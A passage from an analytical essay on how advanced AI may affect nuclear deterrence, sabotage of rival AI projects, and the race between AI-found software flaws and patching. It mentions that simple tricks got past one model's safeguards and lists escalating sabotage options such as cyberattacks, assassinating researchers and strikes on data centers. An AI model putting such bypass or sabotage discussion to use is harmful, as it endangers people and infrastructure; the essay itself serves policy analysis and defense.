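The satellites and missiles are the same in the first two rows, so faster analysis alone cuts the number of warheads needed by almost 90%. Against 100 trucks, the attacker would still need 4,700 warheads, more than any country has deployed. In the last row it would need only 600. Pimpale points out that submarine-launched missiles on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, though China is large enough to keep launchers farther than that from the sea.

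These figures are too high for trucks that have to stay on roads, and they assume that the attacker can't redirect its missiles in flight. But they show why cheap countermeasures work so well. Driving twice as fast quadruples the number of warheads needed, and five convincing decoys for each truck multiply it by six. Lalwani mentions other simple measures, such as covering stretches of road with netting. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, although that might start a war.

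### Cutting communications and stopping missiles

The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. Some countries have bunkers about 700 meters underground, which AI can't make easier to destroy. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. An intruder might delay an order to retaliate long enough for the attacker to find and destroy more weapons.

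The intruder would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and a victim that discovered the intrusion might take it as the start of a war. The intruder also couldn't rehearse on the real network. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon suggests isolating these networks more rigorously and using random code tables on paper. Even a complete break in communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

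Interceptors have less than half an hour to find and hit warheads traveling at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys, but rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify the test data it would learn from. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop a North Korean attack but not a Russian one.

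Past confidence about missile defense is a reason for caution. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts that in 1961 the US Army's research director testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of its planned antimissile system. The United States eventually opened one site, in 1975, and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it would work. The article finds that Americans tend to overestimate new weapons in the short run but underestimate them in the long run, so this history supports doubts about missile defense in 2030 more than in 2050.

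A rival can also avoid the interceptors. Fearon thinks worry about American missile defenses contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances. A desperate government might smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country in advance.

An attacker could combine these methods. Suppose a first strike destroys 95% of a rival's 300 warheads, and interceptors have a 90% chance of stopping each of the remaining 15. On average, 1.5 warheads get through, and the chance that none does is 0.9^15, or about 21%. Many academics would call this a failure, because they think no political goal is worth losing even one or two cities. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been part of American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Brown and Nitze disagreed in much the same way in the 1970s.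 A leader who agreed with Nitze might still not gamble on the 95% estimate, because it would come from simulations.

### Visible and invisible advantages

Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly argue that a window opens when AI gives one state a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. This could happen because AI progresses very quickly, or because the rivals' governments are slow.

They also distinguish advantages that a rival can see from ones that it can't. Filling an ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors takes years and is hard to hide. Better software for analyzing data that a country already collects could arrive overnight, and foreign satellites couldn't see it.

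The window formula from the first section shows why this matters. Time is measured in years from a technical breakthrough, and A is when the attacker can use it in war. In an invented example, an ocean-wide sensor network takes eight years to build (A = 8). The rival notices construction after one year (s = 1) and needs five more years to respond (D = 5), so its response is ready two years early and there is no window (W = 0). In a second invented example, the breakthrough is analysis software, which is usable after one year (A = 1) but invisible to the rival. The rival doesn't notice the problem until year 3 (s = 3) and then needs two years to build decoys (D = 2), so the window lasts four years (W = 4), even though decoys are quicker to build than the response to the sensor network.

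A secret advantage is less useful for coercion, however. To threaten a rival with it, a government has to reveal that it exists, and the rival can then start building decoys.

The rival may also suspect an advantage that does not exist. American analysts misjudged the accuracy of Soviet missiles even though they could watch the flight tests. Analysis software needs no flight tests that a rival could watch, and a government that can't tell whether its trucks are visible may assume that they are. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of such uncertainty before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. Transparency would help, but a faster race would not obviously produce it. In another chapter, Miles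 Brundage argues that competition makes developers cut corners and that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months.

### What if AI progress is very fast?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that their reassurances would be weaker if AI went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes how this might give one country a decisive advantage. In this scenario, a developer automates AI research, each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and a small lead becomes a large one. The country then uses its lead to grow its economy, interfere with rival AI projects and invent unforeseen weapons.

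In Pimpale's version, the window could open without a sudden leap. Missile defense has been at a disadvantage because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the leading country could build interceptors, satellites and missiles much more cheaply, while its rival's costs stayed the same. The rival could keep adding missiles, but each one would cost it more than the leader would spend to counter it.

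This is a serious argument, but Pimpale's numbers don't support so large a change. His illustration cuts the cost of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while a missile still costs $1 million. But he forecasts roughly a tenfold reduction, which would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile, and the attacker would still have cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold cost reduction looks ambitious. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up 49–69% of spending. Eliminating those expenses entirely would make the companies' products two to three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by about 70–80%. He argues that AI would make components cheaper too, which is plausible, but he says his forecast does not depend on better robots.

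The best general reply to the fast-progress argument is that governments act slowly even when technology advances quickly, because they still have to build and test the weapons, write plans and train people. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has found every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe it and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis.

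Slow institutions also delay the defender, though, so this reply works only if the defender has less to do than the attacker. That is probably true for decoys and netting. It is less true for an advantage the defender can't see, because the attacker may only have to install new software, while the defender first has to discover that anything has changed.

The other reply is that even a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Together, the United States and South Korea have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but North Korea's small arsenal makes invading it extremely dangerous. An AI lead that multiplied American wealth would not change this by itself. The United States also held back from attacking the Soviet Union while it had a nuclear monopoly, partly because American leaders thought the public would not accept an attack.

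In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) regards much of the talk about AI transforming deterrence as hype. That may be too dismissive about the 2030s, given how fast AI is improving, but nobody has yet described a convincing way to destroy missile submarines, truck-mounted missiles and silos at the same time. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, winning the race to build it will not let a state rule the world, but if AGI would break deterrence, the states about to lose theirs have reason to take enormous risks before that happens.

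### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using those risks to keep the peace. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting that rival become the only one with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If every government knows this, none will try to race ahead alone. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

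Sabotage could start with cyberattacks that spoil a training run. Delaney lists progressively more violent steps, from cutting data centers' cables and assassinating researchers to missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions meant to destroy a country's electronics. Hendrycks and his coauthors think MAIM partly describes how states will behave anyway, but they want governments to make it more stable, for instance by stating clearly how they would escalate.

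The comparison with the Cold War is partly misleading because MAIM gives governments a reason to act first. Mutual assured destruction was most stable when neither side had such a reason, because each could retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival finishes its project, because afterward would be too late. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

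A government would also need to know how close its rival was to a breakthrough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a government could miss a breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack needlessly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

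Defenders of MAIM can answer some of these objections. Delaney notes that vague limits sometimes deter, as when Russia cannot be sure which incursions would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft. Sabotage could also begin with small cyberattacks, which would show how worried a government was and leave time to negotiate. Threats of such limited attacks are therefore fairly believable. But a cyberattack that delays a project by a few months helps only if the attacker uses those months to catch up, strengthen its nuclear forces or reach an agreement.

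Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that China's sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one person's guesses, but they show where people disagree. Someone who thinks Washington would back down only 20% of the time gets about 8%, and would expect many more of the confrontations to escalate.

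*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a gloomier result with game theory. In its model of a single encounter, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Real governments can punish or reward each other in later encounters, so the model probably overstates the appeal of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes reducing the temptation by making AI projects and the country around them harder to cripple, and puts this ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

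### What would a worried government do?

A government that expects its nuclear deterrent to weaken has several options. States have tried versions of all of them, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Response | Precedent | Conjecture about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and disperse | Russian and Chinese missiles on trucks | More movement and decoys to defeat AI analysis |
| Build more or different weapons | Russia's Poseidon | New arsenals to offset a rival's AI lead |
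| Loosen launch rules | American launch on warning | Local commanders able to launch if AI cuts communications |
| Attack first | Sabotage of nuclear programs | Sabotage or missile strikes on AI projects |
| Negotiate | Treaties limiting missiles and interceptors | Limits on AI development or its military use |

Hiding weapons is the safest of the military options, since it protects a state's deterrent without threatening anyone else's. But trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and submarines that communicate less are harder to control. Building more weapons is riskier because of the security dilemma, and if Pimpale is right about costs, the weaker side would eventually lose that contest anyway.

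Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry more about looser launch rules. A government that fears that hackers will cut its communications may let lower-ranking officers launch without further orders. Fearon notes that the government could also load targets into its missiles before launch and have no contact with them afterward, so that nobody could hijack them in flight. Either measure makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of accidental war.

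In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a preventive war over AI is unlikely. They find it more likely when a state is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to stop a rival from getting one. The country that is ahead might therefore be more dangerous, although most of the debate about MAIM concerns attacks by the country that is behind. According to a later version quoted by the newsletter Import AI, the odds are highest if national leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

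AI companies and officials can encourage those beliefs by talking about a race for a decisive weapon. Early in 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that either government had acted on them. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there, while Chinese experts, according to most reports, expected a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, suggests that China might even prefer to let the United States get to AGI first and then copy it. Spying would serve that plan much better than sabotage, and hackers and thieves have reportedly already taken secrets from American AI companies.

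Governments have taken one small step in negotiation. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on putting that principle into practice. Pimpale doubts that a country with a large AI lead would accept limits that help only its rival. But the leading country would also benefit, because a rival that trusts its own deterrent has less reason to put its missiles on hair-trigger alert.

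## What shortens the window, and at what cost?

Starting defensive work before a capability arrives and getting fixes installed faster probably shorten the window most. Delaying attackers' access to the capability also helps, but the delays in 2026 were short and helped only the defenders who used them.

In the window formula, W = max(0, s + D − A), an open window shrinks by a month if defensive work starts a month earlier (a smaller s), if it takes a month less (a smaller D), or if attackers are delayed by a month (a larger A). Starting earlier risks preparing for the wrong attack. Working faster takes money and skilled people. Delaying attackers usually also delays honest people who would use the same technology well.

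### Starting earlier

In May 2025, Ee and Kraprayoon proposed that AI developers work first with a few organizations whose software many others depend on, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three were partners in Project Glasswing when it began eleven months later, so the idea of giving defenders a head start existed well before the model that made it urgent. But a shortage of people to check and fix what the model found has held the project back ever since.

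A developer's own tests can give more warning than a public release does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Such tests help other defenders only if those defenders learn the results. Publishing every detail could help attackers, but a browser maker needs to know only that a model can build working browser exploits, and a criminal would learn very little from that about how to build one.

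Thresholds agreed in advance save time that organizations would otherwise spend deciding whether to act. OpenAI has one for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to the AI education company SmarterX. The reasons included the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level.

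A company can also weaken its own rules. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

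These thresholds are for deciding when AI developers should slow down, but defenders could use similar ones to decide when to speed up. A health ministry could agree now to release emergency money for new equipment, without further debate, if any model reliably breaks into a simulated hospital network. Since the trigger might be a false alarm, the money should go first to equipment that would also stop ordinary criminals.

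### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in about the project's first six weeks, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them severe, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic did not say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed in total, but one partner, Palo Alto Networks, included over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release.

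The record is clearer for open-source software, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

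Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and one in sixty of the candidates. The 629 fixes were still an improvement on the 202 that VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, had counted about five months into the project. The true number is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix is available, whether or not anyone has installed it.

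In May, only 75 of the first 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported were patched. Anthropic explained that most were still within the 90 days maintainers usually get, and that the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already overloaded. By November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported before August, so the first explanation no longer applied to any that were still unpatched. The second has held up better. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, and they took two weeks on average to patch a severe flaw.

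Human review is the other constraint. The outside firms reviewed 6,376 candidates in the year to November. At that pace, they would need more than four years to review the 28,000 or so that nobody had reviewed or reported. If they did nearly all their reviewing after April, their pace was faster and they would need between two and three years. Since 94% of the candidates they reviewed were real flaws, Anthropic could skip the review and send everything straight to maintainers, as it did with 3,225 flaws, some at the maintainers' request. But that would mostly move the backlog to the maintainers, who are already behind.

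Companies that own their code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release. Early access therefore works best for organizations with engineers to spare, and most of the organizations that got it had them.

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It partly addresses the complaint by publishing on its dashboard a cryptographic hash for each listed finding, a short code computed from the details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that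 the company did not change them after posting it. The hash can prove when Anthropic recorded a flaw, but not how serious the flaw is.

The project also creates a new risk. A list of tens of thousands of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a thief, and it grows as long as models find flaws faster than people fix them.

### Daybreak

OpenAI announced its own program, Daybreak, on 11 May. Its launch partners included Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Oracle and Fortinet, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. The program had three levels of access, from GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards up to models that only approved defenders could use.

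OpenAI reports that its Codex Security tool has scanned more than 30,000 codebases, that people have marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and that over 500,000 have been marked as fixed automatically. These figures measure something different from Anthropic's, which look far worse. OpenAI's come largely from organizations checking their own code as they write it, and probably include many minor bugs and some that never reached a user. Fixing a bug before release is the best outcome, because attackers never see it, but we can learn little from these figures about old software that people already use.

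For severe flaws in finished products, Daybreak faces the same delays as Glasswing. OpenAI researchers used a specialized Daybreak model to find two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which together bypassed one of its protective layers. Google has fixed one, and the other is still waiting for a fix or for the fix to be published.

OpenAI has also tried to help with repairs. It founded Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, and more than 30 open-source projects, including curl, Go and Python, have joined, according to ITPro. In August, OpenAI also let more security companies build its models into their products (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). This is a sensible way to reach a hospital that would never apply for model access itself but already pays somebody to protect its network.

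All these programs compete for the same maintainers' attention. Z.ai also has a ledger, which lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. If three companies separately report the same bug, maintainers have to read all three reports. A shared list would save some of that work, but it would be an even better target for thieves than the separate ledgers.

### Fewer flaws, and less harm from each

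Faster updates shorten D directly, and weekly browser releases have already done so. They also raise the risk of shipping a bad update. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Vendors can catch many such mistakes by releasing an update to a small share of machines first, but this leaves the remaining machines exposed a little longer.

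Rewriting software in a memory-safe language removes many flaws before anyone finds them. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of a block of memory or keep using memory it has already released, and attackers can exploit either mistake to take control. Languages such as Rust and Go prevent most of these errors. About two-thirds of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard that have a number in the public CVE catalog are memory errors. That share may not be typical, because Anthropic scanned many projects written in C, and memory errors are unusually easy to confirm by making the program crash.

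The same list shows the limits of rewriting. One of its worst flaws, a mistake in how the encryption library wolfSSL checks certificates, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. A programmer can make that kind of mistake in any language. Another flaw let an attacker write outside the proper memory in Firecracker, a program written mostly in Rust, because Rust programmers can switch off some of the language's protections where they need to. Rewriting also introduces new mistakes. AI can now do much of the translation, but somebody still has to test the result, and a new version doesn't protect an old device that can't run it.

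Funding maintainers would address the bottleneck that Glasswing exposed. Anthropic supports Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that will help maintainers sort bug reports. Such support probably costs little compared with training a frontier model. It is harder to find people who know an obscure library well enough to change it safely, and more money can't produce them in a few months.

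Some measures don't change W but reduce the harm done while the window is open. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) lists the ordinary weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, including administrators' login pages open to the internet, accounts with more power than they need, and "flat" networks, where an intruder on one machine can easily reach the others. Fixing these helps even against undiscovered flaws and against criminals who don't use AI. Tested backups and a plan for working without computers help a hospital in the same way. This advice isn't new, but many organizations lack the staff to follow it, so repeating it more urgently will probably not achieve much unless someone also pays for help.

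### Keeping the capability from attackers

A thief who steals a model's weights gets its capabilities at once. Protecting the weights costs money and makes researchers' work less convenient, but it takes nothing away from defenders, so it is one of the least controversial measures. But it can preserve a lead only until someone publishes an equivalent model. Open-weight models are about 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, so even perfect security would delay ordinary criminals by little more than that. It may gain more time against a state that would otherwise steal an unreleased model.

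Vetted access means checking who customers are before letting them use a model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register for this access, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple tricks that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Claude models with safeguards switched on, though Claude is their employer's product. Vetting probably stops casual misuse. Ee and Kraprayoon support vetting but acknowledge that it delays useful technology, makes developers' claims hard for outsiders to check, and causes organizations without access to fall behind.

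Z.ai combined vetting with its two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights. According to Axios, it gave selected security partners access first. It published the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted by eWeek, believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly delayed a release of weights for safety reasons.

The two-week delay gave Firefox time for two of its weekly updates, but it was less than 3% of the 18 months that the hypothetical hospitals need. Z.ai also wanted to strengthen the model's safeguards during the delay, but they remained easy to bypass. The delay required little sacrifice and helped slightly, and its main value may be as a precedent. A company that has held back a model for two weeks can more easily do it for three months, which would give many more defenders time to act.

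### Why a six-week delay might gain only three days

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has said that AI companies may have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI development so that risk prevention could keep up, and added that people would have to use the time wisely.

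On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wanted the time mainly to better secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other work, including alignment.

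Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this is probably a slight underestimate.

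Both could be right, because Anthropic delayed one stage of one model and not its research. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods, with help from its existing models, and improve those models through further training. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned since November, so the new model may be better than it would have been without the delay.

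A simple calculation shows how most of a delay can disappear. Suppose a dangerous capability depends on the total amount of research done, and the next model would speed up research by a fraction g. If that model arrives d days late, the company loses g × d days' worth of research at the old speed. It then makes up the loss at the new speed, so the capability arrives late by

g × d / (1 + g)

Delaying an AI model by 42 days sets research back 2.4 days if the model would speed up research by 6%, and 21 days if it would double the speed. The full 42 days are lost only if all research stops. The AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed than this calculation, but Lifland also points out that research continued during the delay.

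The estimate comes from a model of how AI might automate AI research, so it may not fit every capability. If Anthropic's next model were the only one that could build some new kind of exploit, and no rival got there first, that capability could arrive close to six weeks later. Anthropic also loses less when the delay has less effect. If dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, Anthropic has probably lost only about three days of progress relative to its rivals, plus any sales lost from the later release.

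A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and had different work to do in those weeks anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Outsiders cannot check, which supports Adler's demand for verification.

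### Does slowing down lengthen the buffer?

Slower development does not automatically give defenders more time between a capability's first demonstration and the point when attackers get it. The hypothetical hospitals face a 12-month window if they start work at the demonstration. If a slowdown delays everything by six weeks, the demonstration moves from month 0 to month 1.5, attackers get the capability in month 7.5 instead of 6, and the hospitals finish in month 19.5 instead of 18, so the window is still 12 months. It shrinks to 10.5 months only if the hospitals still start in month 0 because they believed a forecast. A delay between the demonstration and the public release, like Z.ai's, helps even defenders who wait for the demonstration before starting.

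Amodei also proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Such a wait can do more than a single delay because it repeats with each new model.

| Measure | Capability | Median delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
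| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
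| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the longer wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Someone would have to enforce the wait, and *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers file a fingerprint of each model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example if a developer needed a new model to stop a harmful one.

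Any limit that leaves research free to continue can end in a sudden jump in capabilities. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to cap how well new models may predict text. They support the cap but warn that companies would keep discovering better methods they were not allowed to use. If the cap then ended, or somebody broke it or stole the methods, progress could quickly return to almost where it would have been without the cap. Defenders who had based their plans on the slower pace would get very little warning.

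The larger dispute is over how much time is enough. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risks very small. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than that, he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Their main concern is losing control of AI, which patching hospital software would not prevent. A slowdown could therefore be worthwhile even if it did little for software security.

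### When does a defensive tool also help attackers?

A defensive tool helps attackers when it works on systems they don't control and gives them something they can use before the owner reacts. A program that finds flaws does both. A program that lists a hospital's machines, sorts its alarms or installs its updates mostly does not, because it needs the hospital's permission to run. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want developers to put more effort into the second kind of program and less into finding more flaws.

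The same flaw-finding tool can help defenders in some settings and attackers in others. A company that scans new code before releasing it can remove flaws before attackers see the program. With a medical device already in use, both sides can start looking for flaws on the same day, and the attacker may need only hours to build an exploit while the hospital waits months for a fix. Wide access to these tools therefore tends to make new software safer and old software more dangerous, at least until somebody replaces it.

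Attackers can also break in through security products. Ee and Kraprayoon cite Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks, such as firewalls. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon used flaws in Fortinet, Ivanti and Cisco equipment to enter important American networks. An AI agent with permission to repair every machine in a company would be at least as tempting a target, so its owner should limit what it can change without a person's approval.

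### Who is left unprotected?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. As Toner describes their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would lock down model weights, and safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks. The plan is attractive because, while it works, it protects everyone, including organizations that do nothing to protect themselves. If it fails, all those organizations are exposed at once. For hacking, the plan would have failed within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement unless someone had stopped Z.ai. It makes more sense for biological weapons, where some defenses take years and attackers also need materials and skill.

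Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer well than enforce nonproliferation, since enforcement would grow more intrusive as the capability got cheaper. She says many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want delays of only a year or two, which she mostly supports. Her approach leaves out anyone whose defenses take longer to put in place than the buffer lasts, such as the hospitals. She admits that it might not be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

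Saxe argues for wide access to AI because defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization, so he thinks AI has more to offer defenders. Criminals will also avoid closed models that log what they do. He would therefore let defenders use the best closed models under monitoring and have American companies release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he fears, much of the democratic world will let Chinese models run commands on its servers.

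Saxe's case is good for companies with security teams, but it is weaker for other organizations by his own test, "who adopts the capabilities in what way and how fast." A criminal can start using a new open-weight model within days, while a water utility may take years. Saxe wrote on 1 July, before GLM-5.3 and the autumn's attacks, when he could fairly say that no crisis had come. His worry about Chinese models is reasonable, because testers can't rule out hidden behavior in a model they did not train. But "control" is too strong a word, since Z.ai can't alter a copy that someone else has downloaded. American companies could also offer a safer alternative to Chinese models without publishing their strongest hacking models.

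Ee and Kraprayoon focus on the organizations that the other proposals leave out. They want governments to copy Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid for COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Officials would first decide which defenders matter most, beginning with those in energy, water, transport and communications. National laboratories would test AI tools on copies of real control systems, so that a mistake could not cut off anyone's water. Engineers would then install the tools at utilities and hospitals and train the staff.

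This is the most convincing of the four positions, because most of the delay in 2026 came after someone had found a flaw. It is also expensive and slow, and it would still leave out most organizations in poorer countries, as well as small businesses, which would be a low priority for any government. So far, governments have spent little on it. ARPA-H, an American health agency, is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. That may be enough to develop a good tool but not to pay people to install it, since it comes to around $7,000 for each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States.
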